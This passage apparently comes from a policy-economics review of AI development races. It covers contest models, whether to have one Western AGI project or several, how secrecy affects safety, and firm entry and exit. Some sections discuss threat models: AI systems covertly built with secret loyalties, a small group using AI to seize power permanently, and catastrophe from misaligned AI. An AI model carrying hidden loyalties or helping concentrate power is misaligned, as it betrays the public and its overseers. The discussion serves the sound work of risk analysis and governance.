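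Choi and colleagues propose setting liability correctly, reducing the first-mover advantage and encouraging more varied technology, with direct regulation of risky releases if that is not enough. None of these remedies involves closing or merging firms, so supporters of several competitors can cite them, although the paper does not compare them with a merger.

A merger would also have a drawback if the merged firm kept only one of the two technologies. When the correlation between their risks is 0.5, there is a 4.5 per cent chance that the technology it kept is unsafe and the one it dropped is safe. The firm would then have nothing to sell in the second period. If the risks were perfectly correlated, this could not happen and the second technology would be worth nothing.

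### Several attempts at the same problem

That 4.5 per cent is a small example of a more general argument, that more independent attempts at a hard problem raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, apply this argument to companies that post a research problem and pay for the best solution. They agree with earlier economists, including Fullerton and McAfee, that each competitor works less hard when there are more of them, but find that a wider range of solutions can more than make up for the lost effort.

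In one version of their model, the quality of a solution depends on effort and luck. Going from two competitors to five reduces each one's effort by 36 per cent. Suppose that doubling effort adds one point of quality and that luck has a standard deviation of 4 points. The lower effort then reduces quality by 0.6 points, but choosing the best of five solutions instead of the best of two raises it by 2.9. This result assumes that the sponsor cares only about the best solution, and a sponsor who cared about average quality would want to limit the number of competitors.

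The argument is much weaker when research consists of trial and error. Terwiesch and Xu model this as many experiments with unpredictable results. Each competitor's number of experiments follows the formula for the lottery contest, so the total rises as competitors join. But one company could run just as many experiments itself. Terwiesch and Xu prove that a sponsor gains nothing from such a contest unless outsiders can experiment more cheaply.

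A large AI company could test many safety methods even without rivals. The case for separate companies therefore depends on whether they know different things or make different guesses about what will work. If two companies merged, the new company could keep both research teams, but its managers would probably choose between them sooner than the market would.

Terwiesch and Xu also assume that one competitor's luck is independent of another's. If every company's design has the same hidden flaw, five attempts are no better than one. Choi and colleagues point out that most advanced language systems are adapted from a few underlying models and can inherit the same faults. AI companies also hire each other's researchers and copy methods that work, so five companies may have only one or two distinct approaches among them.

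Diversity also has a drawback that does not show up in the search for a best solution. The next table assumes that each design has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. "Half correlated" means an even chance that all the designs turn out alike and an even chance that their risks are independent.

| Designs in use | At least one is safe | At least one is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 10% |
| Two, independent | 99% | 19% |
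| Two, half correlated | 94.5% | 14.5% |
| Five, independent | over 99.9% | 41% |
| Five, half correlated | 95% | 25% |
| Any number, identical | 90% | 10% |

Having more designs, and more varied ones, raises both figures. If an accident does limited damage and other companies can adopt whatever works, the middle column matters most and diversity is valuable. Diversity also makes it less likely that every system fails together. Choi and colleagues cite the danger that a flaw in one dominant model could disrupt banks, hospitals and government agencies at once. But if a single unsafe design can cause a catastrophe for everyone, the right-hand column matters most and fewer companies are safer, as in Gan's variant with a fixed hazard for each firm.

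Companies could get the benefit without the danger by exploring many designs and releasing few. They would have to test their designs safely before release and share what they learn. A single project could order its teams to share, whereas competitors have commercial reasons not to.

### One project or several

The objection about power applies most clearly to proposals for a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that putting all Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that the answer is very uncertain.

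One concern is that a single project would face fewer outside checks. Employees of a rival company have the expertise to recognise wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Forethought gives the example of secret loyalties, where someone has covertly built an AI system to serve a particular person or group. If each rival of the company responsible independently has a 30 per cent chance of discovering this, the chance that at least one does so is 76 per cent when the industry has five companies in total, 51 per cent when it has three, 30 per cent when it has two and zero when it has one. Each company that leaves therefore weakens this check by more than the last one did. Government inspectors or independent auditors could do some of the same work, but a single project closely tied to the government might have influence over them.

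Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems widely and cheaply. A lone project could keep its most capable AI for itself, and if AI became powerful enough, everyone else would fall far behind. Forethought expects such a project to work more closely with the US government than several companies would, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. In the extreme case, a small group that controlled both the project and the government could use them to seize power permanently.

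*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how market power might become political power. In this scenario, governments worried about growth and foreign competition exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use that advantage to take over other industries, such as energy and logistics, and then become partners of the security services. Eventually they can punish a firm or a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho therefore considers competition policy a critical tool. He presents the scenario's outcome as unlikely but extreme, and says this route to it depends on how hard it is for other companies to catch up with the leaders.

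People who favour a single project can reply that careful design would limit its power. Its rules could let many companies adapt and sell its models, require it to be open about its capabilities, and forbid it from lobbying politicians. In the most restrictive design Forethought describes, the project would only do the initial training of models and test their safety. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers.

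Forethought doubts that such rules would last. A company with competitors has to sell its products to survive, whereas a single project would open its models to others only while the policy remained in force. The project might also become powerful enough to ignore the rules. This is a serious problem, but regulators would also struggle to control several very powerful companies, especially if those companies cooperated.

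Another reply is that a single project could be better at preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without having paid to develop it, and a theft could put the technology in dangerous hands. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to spend on defending them. But it would also be a more attractive target, and the government could help several companies improve their security. Forethought thinks this help would probably be enough, but lists this among the points on which it could be wrong.

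Supporters of one project also argue that it would end racing between Western companies, but it would not end racing with China. Pooling the West's computing power might increase the American lead and leave more time for safety work, or it might prompt China to pool its own resources and speed up. A centralised project might also be slower because of bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas. Someone who mainly wants the West to stay ahead would see this as a drawback, while someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might welcome it.

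Sharing control among several governments might stop any one of them from dominating. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the pros and cons of an international project and describes the best version of one. Its author describes the note as closer to work in progress and tentatively favours the idea, so the case against a single project is not settled even within Forethought.

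The objection about power is much weaker against a modest limit. If a limit left three companies instead of five, they could still expose each other and compete for customers. A regulator could therefore accept nearly all of Forethought's analysis and still want somewhat fewer companies.

### What the disagreement turns on

Which position is more convincing depends largely on the size of the shared catastrophe risk. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, so in its view a single project could lower that risk by at most 10 percentage points. Replacing three racing firms with one lowers the risk by 69 points in one of Gan's two calibrations and by 21 points in the other.

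These figures have to be weighed against the danger of concentrated power. For someone who considers a permanent dictatorship half as bad as a catastrophe, a single project that lowered the risk of catastrophe by 5 points would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of dictatorship by less than 10 points. If it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 21 points, the limit would be 42 points. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad would halve both limits. No model in this literature estimates how much a single project would raise the chance of dictatorship, so people have to rely on their own judgement about how governments and companies behave.

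How easily mistakes can be reversed matters as much as the size of the risk. The argument about learning from releases assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe technology. In Choi and colleagues' model, with a liability of 1,000, an early release by a single firm is worth 80 if the firm can withdraw the technology and −20 if it cannot. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight models because these models reduce the first-mover advantage. But this policy would also make mistakes harder to reverse, because a company cannot take back a model once it has published the weights for anyone to download.

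Concentrated power may be irreversible too. A government can break up a company that grows too powerful only while the government is still stronger. A wait-and-see approach could therefore be as risky for mergers as for model releases.

Forethought thinks that the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project could be accountable or answer to almost nobody, and regulation of several companies could be effective or useless. A good version of either would depend heavily on how competently the US government ran the project or regulated the companies.

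## What competitors know about each other

Rivals can expose each other's wrongdoing, learn from each other's releases or match each other's restraint only if they can see what the others are doing. AI companies can test any model that a rival sells, but they cannot see the models it uses internally or know how much it would pay to stay ahead. What they can see also affects how hard they compete and whether limiting the number of competitors would slow the leader.

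### When each firm knows only its own strength

The all-pay auction has an exact solution for private information. Suppose that n firms value the prize at amounts between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and that each firm knows only its own valuation. Firms with higher valuations bid more, so the firm with the highest valuation wins. A firm with valuation v could bid as if its valuation were z. It would then win if all n − 1 rivals had valuations below z, so its expected profit would be

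v · z^(n−1) − b(z),

where b(z) is the bid of a firm with valuation z. In equilibrium no firm gains by bidding as if it had another valuation, so this expression must be highest at z = v. Its slope there is zero if

b′(v) = (n − 1)v^(n−1).

A firm with a valuation of zero bids nothing, so this gives

b(v) = ((n − 1)/n)v^n.

*Open vs. Sealed* (2026), a study of auctions for trading opportunities on blockchains, relates this bid to the bid in an ordinary sealed auction, where only the winner pays. In that auction, the firm would bid (n − 1)v/n. The all-pay bid equals that amount multiplied by v^(n−1), the firm's chance of winning.

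Averaging over all valuations and summing across firms gives expected total spending of (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is also the average valuation of the second-strongest firm. The expected highest bid is (n − 1)/(2n), because the highest valuation raised to the power n is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with an average of one half.

| Private valuations between 0 and 1 | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms |
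|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total spending | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Expected spending per firm | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Expected highest bid | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Bid of a firm with valuation 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| Bid of a firm with valuation 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Going from two firms to five raises the bids of firms with valuations above about 0.85 and lowers everyone else's. A firm with a middling valuation has little hope of beating four rivals, so it bids almost nothing. A firm with a very high valuation still expects to win, but it is more likely to face a rival whose valuation is nearly as high, so it bids more.

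The leader gets faster as more firms join if the firms don't know each other's valuations. With equal firms that do know them, the leader gets slower, and the expected highest bid falls from 67 to 56 per cent of the prize as the field grows from two firms to five. A regulator who wants a slower leader would therefore keep the field small in the first case and large in the second.

The formula assumes that valuations are independent, but AI companies estimate the value of winning from much of the same evidence. *All-Pay Auctions with Different Forfeits* draws on a more general solution by Krishna and Morgan, in which a bidder can infer something about the others' information from its own.

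### How much of the difference comes from secrecy

Those two cases differ both in what the firms know and in whether they are equally strong. We can separate the two effects by keeping valuations random but letting every firm see all of them before bidding. Only the two strongest firms then bid, and the earlier formulas for unequal firms give these averages.

| | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
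| Expected total spending, private valuations | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Expected total spending, known valuations | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Expected highest bid, private valuations | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Expected highest bid, known valuations | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

The leader gets faster as firms join even when the firms know everything about each other, so most of the reversal comes from their unequal strengths. With more firms, there are more likely to be two strong ones. *On the Efficiency of All-Pay Mechanisms* (2015) proves that, when valuations are known, the highest bid averages at least half the second-highest valuation, so the leader cannot stay slow once it has a strong rival.

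Secrecy also has an effect, though a smaller one. Letting firms see how strong their rivals are reduces total spending however many firms compete, because weaker firms learn that they are outmatched. It slows the leader when there are two or three firms but speeds it up when there are five, because the two strongest of five are usually close in strength and now know it.

Firms may also be unsure of their own costs. In *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information*, Wasser (2010) studied a version of the lottery contest and found that total effort is lower when no firm knows any firm's costs, including its own, than when each firm knows at least its own.

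### When firms do not know how many rivals they have

A company may not know whether a start-up or a government is secretly building a competing system. Suppose that four firms might compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 100. Half the time all four compete, and half the time only two do, chosen at random. A firm that is competing should think four competitors twice as likely as two, because it always competes when there are four but only half the time when there are two. It would spend 25 if it knew it had one rival and 18.75 if it knew it had three. If it doesn't know, it spends the average of these amounts, weighted by how likely each case is, which is 20.8.

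| Lottery contest, prize of 100 | Total spending with two firms | Total spending with four firms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser announces the number | 50 | 75 | 62.5 |
| Organiser keeps it secret | 41.7 | 83.3 | 62.5 |

If three firms were certain to compete, they would spend 66.7. Myerson and Wärneryd (2006) prove more generally, in *Population uncertainty in contests*, that total spending is lower when the number of firms is uncertain than when it is fixed at the same average, as long as at least one firm is sure to take part. *A note on Poisson contests* (2015) counts this reduction as a social benefit where the spending is wasteful.

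In this example, announcing the number of competitors, as opposed to fixing it, does not change average spending. Two firms spend more when they know they have no other rivals, but an organiser could not exploit this for long by announcing only small fields, because firms would soon learn that silence meant four competitors. Keeping the number secret does make total spending more variable. If discoveries arrive at a rate proportional to total spending, this makes the average wait 8 per cent longer.

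In the all-pay auction with equal firms, average total spending is again the same whether or not the organiser announces the number of competitors. In the example, announcing it raises the expected highest bid from 56.8 to 61.9. But an announcement can lower the expected highest bid when a firm might have no rivals, because a firm that knows it is alone needn't bid. If each of five firms competes with a probability of 40 per cent, the expected highest bid is 41.8 with an announcement and 43.0 without one. *Agent Failures in All-Pay Auctions* (2017) finds that a bidder earns more when its rivals are less likely to turn up. In the five-firm example, each firm that competes expects a profit of 13, compared with zero if it were certain to face a rival.

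These differences are small, but a larger one arises when potential rivals are unlikely to compete. Münster (2006), in *Contests with an unknown number of contestants*, shows that when only a small fraction of potential contestants is likely to be active, adding more of them makes each active one spend more. In a lottery contest for a prize of 100, if each potential firm has a 10 per cent chance of competing, an active firm spends 2.5 with one potential rival and 8.4 with four. If the chance is 90 per cent, the same increase in potential rivals reduces its spending from 22.5 to 17.1.

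Shutting down a well-known competitor would probably raise spending per firm, whereas convincing AI companies that no secret project exists would lower it.

### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race safer

Secrecy affects safety too. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know no capabilities, only their own (private knowledge), or everyone's (public knowledge), and Emery-Xu and colleagues repeat the comparison with luck added to the race. In their main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Without luck, the chance of disaster is 49 per cent under both private and public knowledge. With luck, public knowledge is more dangerous if m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6, and private knowledge is more dangerous below that.

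Two equally capable states that can see each other show why luck matters so much. If one cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Balancing gain against cost as in the 2013 model, with enmity e, gives

s = 2/(me),

or s = 1 if that is more than 1. Solving the same conditions for a state that leads by 0.5 gives the last column of the next table.

| Chance of disaster, public capabilities, e = 0.9 | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.5 |
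|---|---|---|
| m = 5 | 56% | 41% |
| m = 10 | 78% | 53% |
| No luck | 100% | 44% |

Luck helps most in close races, which are also the races where public knowledge is dangerous. When the leader is ahead by 0.5, a little luck can do harm. At m = 10, the follower keeps safety at only 0.18 but still wins 19 per cent of the time.

When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states that expect to be behind and cut safety to compensate. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that these states cut safety less as luck becomes more important. As in the 2013 model, states that do not know their own capability are never more dangerous than states that do.

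Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is better in a new field, where progress is unpredictable, and that secrecy is better in the final stage of a race or when the technology is well understood. They expect a race to be decisive when the technology is an iteration of an existing one. Frontier models are largely iterations of earlier models.

Two historical examples give this theory some support. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up and launched its own within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and this did not set off a race.

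Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the same period to show the danger of a large gap that nobody can verify. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure might have prevented the buildup. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Most of the buildup therefore came after it knew it was ahead, so fear of a hidden Soviet lead can explain only how the buildup began.

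### Hidden capabilities and the temptation to race

Knowledge of rivals also matters in a race that lasts for years, because a firm may hold back only as long as it believes its rival is holding back too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines a race between two firms that start level and can each hide their newest models for a fixed time before releasing them. Their released models advance exactly as fast as safety research. Each firm keeps to this pace as long as everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with the same pace. If it sees anything else, it races for ever.

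A firm that secretly speeds up therefore gets a head start. If its rival finds out after a lag L, and safety research advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, the firm will have built a lead of L(1 − g) by then. The rival can then race too, but cannot catch up. The firm has to weigh this advantage against the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

Suppose that developing at top speed raises a firm's profit by 40 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 30 per cent. Firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year, and safety research advances at half of top speed. Once released models are ahead of safety research, disaster strikes at a constant rate of 8 per cent a year. If both firms keep to the pace of safety research, each firm's future profits are worth 10 times its current annual profit. Racing is worth 7.7 times current annual profit if the rival responds immediately,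 8.9 times if the rival takes a year to find out, and slightly more than 10 times if it takes two years. The firms can therefore sustain the slower pace only if each would find out that the other was racing within just under two years.

| Rate of disaster when ahead of safety research | Longest lag that allows restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | 8 months |
| 8% a year | 2 years |
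| 10% a year | 3.3 years |
| 20% a year or more | Any |

Transparency matters only in the middle rows, where the danger is moderate. If the danger is low, firms race even when they can see everything, and if it is high enough, each keeps to the pace whatever its rival does. In the middle rows, racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside body such as METR that would track their internal research.

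In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, the hidden information is instead whether a rival has stopped. A firm that stops does so for good, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. They show that if news travels too slowly, both firms may race for ever, which makes disaster certain. If it travels fast enough, both firms stop in every equilibrium, but each would like to stop second. Faster news reduces what a firm gains by waiting, and the amount by which the firms overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

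Faster news can also do harm when firms don't trust each other. Suppose some firms would never stop, and a firm cannot tell whether its rival is one of them. Two sensible firms might agree to stop on the same day. But if each would quickly learn whether the other had stopped, each would be tempted to keep going until it found out.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a year of racing carries a two-in-three chance of disaster, and each firm sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is sensible. If news about a rival takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, stopping together is an equilibrium. If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, the temptation to wait destroys that equilibrium, and both firms race for ever. If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore leave firms worse off, though only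 at intermediate levels of trust.

Both papers study two firms, so they do not directly show how secrecy interacts with the number of competitors. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for why everyone eventually stops extends to any number of firms if firms see each other stop immediately. If that news arrives slowly, a larger field probably makes restraint harder, because each firm has more rivals to check and more reasons for doubt. If each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of being sensible, the chance that all of a firm's rivals are sensible is 90 per cent in a field of two but only 66 per cent in a field of five.

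### What a public list of licensed firms would reveal

Limiting entry would change what firms know about each other as well as how many compete. For example, a regulator might cut the number of firms from five, each with a private valuation, to two, and the licensing process might reveal the remaining firms' valuations to each other.

| | Expected total spending | Expected highest bid |
|---|---|---|
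| Five firms, private valuations | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Two firms chosen at random, known valuations | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Two strongest firms, known valuations | 0.61 | 0.43 |

If the regulator picks firms at random, as Menicucci's uncertain organiser did, publicity adds to the effect of having fewer competitors, and both figures fall by half or more. But a real licensing scheme would almost certainly favour the strongest firms. Total spending then falls by only 8 per cent and the leader gets slightly faster, because the excluded firms were bidding little and the remaining two now know they are closely matched.

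A list of names would reveal much less than this, since everyone in the industry already knows who the main developers are. It could make firms more confident that they have no secret rivals, but only if the regulator could detect unlicensed projects and firms believed the list was complete.

The reporting conditions attached to a licence would probably matter more, but the two lines of research on safety have conflicting implications for them. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, it is safer to let rivals see each other's internal progress, so that nobody can race unnoticed. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, it is safer to hide how close the firms are if the race is decisive.

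An evaluator might partly satisfy both by confirming, without publishing any test results, that each firm was keeping to an agreed pace. But firms that kept to the same pace would still know they were roughly level. If the agreement then collapsed, they would be in a close race in which each firm knew its rivals' progress, which is the most dangerous kind in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

### Measuring leads and secrecy

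Researchers could test how much AI companies know about each other by asking them for sealed forecasts of their rivals' next AI systems, including completion dates and performance. Accurate forecasts would favour theoretical models that assume complete information. If a company's forecasts were no better than an outsider's, private information would be the better assumption.

To estimate how decisive the race is, researchers would need to know how often the company with more computing power or better internal results goes on to release the better model, and how this depends on the size of its advantage. Public test scores are not enough, because two companies can appear equal while one is using a much stronger model internally. An auditor with access to several companies could record when each first used a model internally, when it released that model, and when its rivals learned what the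 model could do. The date when rivals learned this determines the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and it may come well before release if employees talk or change jobs.

Companies' reactions to surprises about their rivals' progress would also be informative. In the all-pay auction with known valuations, a follower should cut its spending when a rival unexpectedly shows that it is far ahead. If the rival turns out to be only just ahead, Emery-Xu and colleagues' model implies that both companies will shorten their safety testing if the race is decisive. Records of testing time before and after such news would show whether companies shorten it.

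The effect of a lead can depend on how hostile the competitors are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In this model, a moderately hostile follower holds back unless it catches up with the leader. A regulator would therefore have to judge how much each firm minds losing, which firms have an incentive to misreport.

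## How many firms stay in when nobody limits entry

A rule that allowed only three developers would change nothing if only three were going to compete anyway, but it would exclude seven firms if ten were. How many would compete without a limit depends on what it costs to take part, when firms have to pay, and what happens to a firm that leaves while its rivals carry on.

### A hard problem and a small field

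Armstrong and colleagues took the number of teams as given. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, asked what determines it. In their model, if a team invests x and its rivals together invest y, the team develops a dominant AGI with probability

a · x/(b + x + y).

Here a is the best chance the team could have with its technology, and b measures how hard the research is. This is the lottery rule, except that even a team with no rivals can fail, and no amount of money can raise its chance above a.

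Each team tries to make its chance of winning as high as possible, and stops only when it would expect to lose money by going further. With a prize of V, a team's expected winnings cover its investment as long as all the teams together invest no more than

aV − b.

Naudé and Dimitri call this figure the team's competition coefficient. Suppose the prize is 100, b is 10, and two teams have best chances of 40 and 35 per cent. Their coefficients are 30 and 25. The stronger team invests 30, which gives it a 30 per cent chance of success and an expected profit of zero. The weaker team stays out because, with 30 already invested, each dollar it put in would return at most 88 cents. For the same reason, only teams with the highest coefficient take part, however many teams there are.

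If several teams tie for the highest coefficient, the model does not determine how many of them invest. Five equal teams might invest 6 each, or one might invest 30 and the others nothing. Total investment and the chance that somebody develops AGI are the same either way, so limiting the number of equal teams would affect neither. If one team is stronger than all the others, removing it would lower total investment from 30 to 25 and the chance of success from 30 to 25 per cent. The exclusion principle fails here because the leader was already investing as much as it could without expecting a loss.

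The prediction of a small field depends heavily on what the teams want. If the stronger team maximised its profit instead, it would invest only 10 when it had no rival, and the weaker team would then find it worthwhile to enter. In equilibrium, the stronger team would invest 4.4 and the weaker one 20.6. If both teams maximised profit, they would invest about 9 and 7, and more teams like the weaker one would want to enter. A field of firms that answer to shareholders could therefore be larger than the main result suggests.

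Naudé and Dimitri also add an intermediate prize for a team whose AI is advanced but not dominant. Suppose this prize is worth 20 and the stronger team's maximum chance of winning it is 50 per cent. The team's coefficient rises by 10, so it invests 40 instead of 30, and its chance of developing a dominant AGI rises from 30 to 32 per cent. An intermediate prize can also change which team invests. If the prize were worth 50 and the weaker team's maximum chance of winning it were 65 per cent, only the weaker team would invest.

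Naudé and Dimitri suggest that governments offer intermediate prizes, partly to raise the amount a team must invest to compete. They accept that this would make a dominant AGI more likely and public control more urgent. The proposal therefore looks like a mistake for a regulator who wants a slower race, at least on its own. Companies can already earn an intermediate prize by selling models that fall well short of AGI, which may help explain why they invest so much.

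### A good guess about the number

Naudé and Dimitri thought perhaps half a dozen teams could seriously compete for AGI. As evidence, they cited American patent applications in machine learning, where Amazon, IBM and Google were far ahead of the others. The comparison left out Chinese firms.

The guess about the number of firms has held up well, since only a handful of companies develop frontier AI today. The patent figures did not predict well which companies these would be. Of the three leading applicants, only Google is now in the front group. Anthropic started in 2021 and xAI in 2023. A regulator who had licensed only the patent leaders in 2018 would have excluded OpenAI.

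The presence of a handful of competitors only weakly supports the model, though. Taken literally, the model predicts one team unless others tie with it exactly. Several unequal companies could all be investing because they want profit, or because each overestimates its own chances. Such overconfidence would make the field less stable, since a few disappointing results could persuade a company or its investors to give up.

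### Paying at the start or paying as you go

Economists who studied patent races in the late 1970s found that each firm's response to an additional rival depends on when it pays for its research. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm makes one payment at the start. A larger payment tends to bring its discovery sooner, but luck determines the exact date, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. With two or more firms in the race, each additional rival makes every firm invest less. The first discovery still comes sooner on average, because the newcomer adds more research than the others cut.

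In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption: firms choose how much to spend on research per year and stop paying as soon as anyone succeeds, though they may also pay a fixed cost at the start. Under this assumption, each additional rival makes every firm spend at a higher rate.

A new rival lowers a firm's chance of winning in both models. In Loury's model the cost of a given research programme does not change, so the programme becomes a worse investment. In Lee and Wilde's model the new rival also shortens the race, so the firm expects to pay for less time. Delbono and Lambertini (2017), in *Innovation and product market concentration*, quote a similar explanation by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, who adds that the net effect is a stronger incentive to invest.

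The example in the next table uses a prize of 100 and an interest rate of 10 per cent a year. Each firm makes the discovery at a yearly rate equal to a tenth of the square root of its spending, so a lone firm that spends 25 takes two years on average to make it. Spending is a single payment in Loury's model and a yearly amount in Lee and Wilde's.

| Prize of 100 | 1 firm | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms |
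|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at the start: spending per firm | 9.3 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 7.6 |
| Paid at the start: average wait for the first discovery | 39 months | 17 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Paid until someone wins: spending per firm per year | 5.4 | 12.9 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| Paid until someone wins: average spending per firm over the race | 23.2 | 18.0 | 13.6 | 8.9 |
| Paid until someone wins: average wait for the first discovery | 52 months | 17 months | 10 months | 5 months |

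The two models differ less than their reputation suggests. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms with more rivals spend faster, but each spends less over the whole race because the race is much shorter. In both models, cutting the field from five firms to two lowers the industry's total spending and roughly doubles or triples the wait. The models differ on whether each remaining firm would then work more or less intensively, which may matter most to someone who fears that haste makes individual firms careless.

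Both results assume that the winner takes everything. Delbono and Lambertini instead model firms that compete in a product market before and after the discovery. The discovery lowers the winner's production costs but leaves its rivals in business. In their simulations, total research can rise with the number of firms, fall with it, or rise and then fall. When research is productive and the cost saving is small, total research peaks at three firms, and going from five firms to three raises it by about 7 per cent. When the saving is large enough to almost drive the losers out, total research keeps rising as firms join. What people usually mean by a race for AGI is closer to the case with the large saving, while the release of a slightly better model looks more like the case with the small one.

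### Why too many firms may enter

If each firm must also pay a fixed set-up cost, the example gives a definite number of entrants. Firms keep joining until the next one could not expect to recover that cost.

| Set-up cost per firm | Firms that enter |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 15 | 3 |
| 20 | 2 |

The numbers of firms are the same in both models. A limit of three would remove two firms when the set-up cost is 10 and would have no effect when it is 15 or more. If the cost of a competitive training run grows faster than the prize, the number of firms will therefore fall even without a limit on entry.

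Loury concluded that free entry can bring in more firms than would be best for society, even if the technology poses no danger. That conclusion still holds under Lee and Wilde's change to the model. In the example with costs paid at the start, a single firm would expect a profit of 56 after paying a set-up cost of 10, while five firms would expect a combined profit of only 5. The five firms make the discovery two and a half years earlier on average, but they spend so much on duplicated research that almost nothing is left of the prize.

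Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, explain why this happens in markets generally. An entrant counts all its sales as a gain, including those it takes from existing firms. Society gains nothing when a customer simply changes supplier, but it bears the entrant's set-up cost. Entry is therefore worth more to the firm than to society if existing firms cut their output in response and prices are above the cost of making one more unit.

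The excess can be large. In a market with identical products and a simple straight-line demand curve, the number of firms that enter, N, and the best number for society, M, satisfy

(N + 1)² = (M + 1)³.

If three firms would be best, seven enter, and if eight would be best, twenty-six enter. This excess entry does less damage than one might expect. With seven firms instead of three, society loses about 8 per cent of the market's maximum possible value. Mankiw and Whinston note that a licence fee would help in this case by making entry more expensive.

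Variety can reverse the result. An entrant with a different product cannot charge the customers who prefer it for the full benefit they receive, so too few firms may enter. By this reasoning, whether AI has too many developers depends on how different their models are. If companies train similar models on similar data and undercut each other, an additional one mostly takes business from the rest. A company that tries an unusual approach to safety adds value that its profits do not reflect.

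None of these calculations includes a risk of catastrophe. Counting the risk that each firm imposes on others would strengthen the case that free entry brings in too many firms, while the benefits of having several competitors would weaken it.

### Which costs fit an AI company

For AI companies, data centres are mostly an upfront cost, while salaries, electricity and rented computing seem to be ongoing costs.

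In these models, it matters whether a payment would stop if a rival won. A company with a ten-year computing contract pays every month, but it has to keep paying after it loses, so the contract works like a single payment at the start. A company that uses its own chips for research has already bought them, but it gives up the revenue it could earn by serving customers with them. That cost does stop, because the company can go back to serving customers at any time. Firms in Gan's model face this kind of choice when they split their computing between research and customers.

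Loury's model therefore seems a better guide to how large a data centre a company will build, and Lee and Wilde's to how intensively it will use the one it has. If so, the effect of removing a competitor could change over time. In the example, going from three firms to two cuts each firm's yearly spending from 16.7 to 12.9 when costs are ongoing, but raises its initial investment from 10.5 to 12.3 when costs are paid upfront. After a closure, the remaining companies might use their data centres less intensively for a while, then build bigger ones than they would have otherwise. This is a guess from two simple models, and neither accounts for the way one AI race leads straight into the next, with the losing firm usually keeping its staff and trying again.

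Sunk costs also make firms slow to leave. A newcomer will enter only if it expects to recover everything it will spend, whereas a company that has already built its data centres will stay if it expects to recover what it has yet to spend. *Free Exit And Social Inefficiency* extends Mankiw and Whinston's argument to firms that can recover part of their fixed costs by leaving, and finds that too few may leave when demand turns out to be low.

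Suppose three firms share a market worth 30 and each could sell its equipment for 8. Each earns 10 by staying, so nobody leaves. But if one did, the other two would serve its customers, and the three firms together would gain the 8 from selling its equipment. AI companies could likewise sell or rent out many of their chips, so if the AI market turned out smaller than expected, a regulator might find more companies still competing than the market needed.

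### Why firms stay in a race they expect to regret

Firms may also stay because leaving would not protect them, as happens in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model when the number of firms exceeds the critical number. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* isolates this motive in a model of two competitors who decide when to deploy AGI.

An AGI is worth V to the competitor that deploys it first, and deploying it costs I. It is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both competitors suffer a loss of D. In the simplest version the follower gets no share of the prize, so the expected payoffs are

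πV − (1 − π)D − I for the leader, and −(1 − π)D for the follower.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a competitor leads or follows, so it cancels out when the competitor compares the two. Leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I/π. But deployment is worth its risks to the leader only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. When V is between these two values, in the "suicide region", a competitor would rather deploy first than second but expects to lose by deploying.

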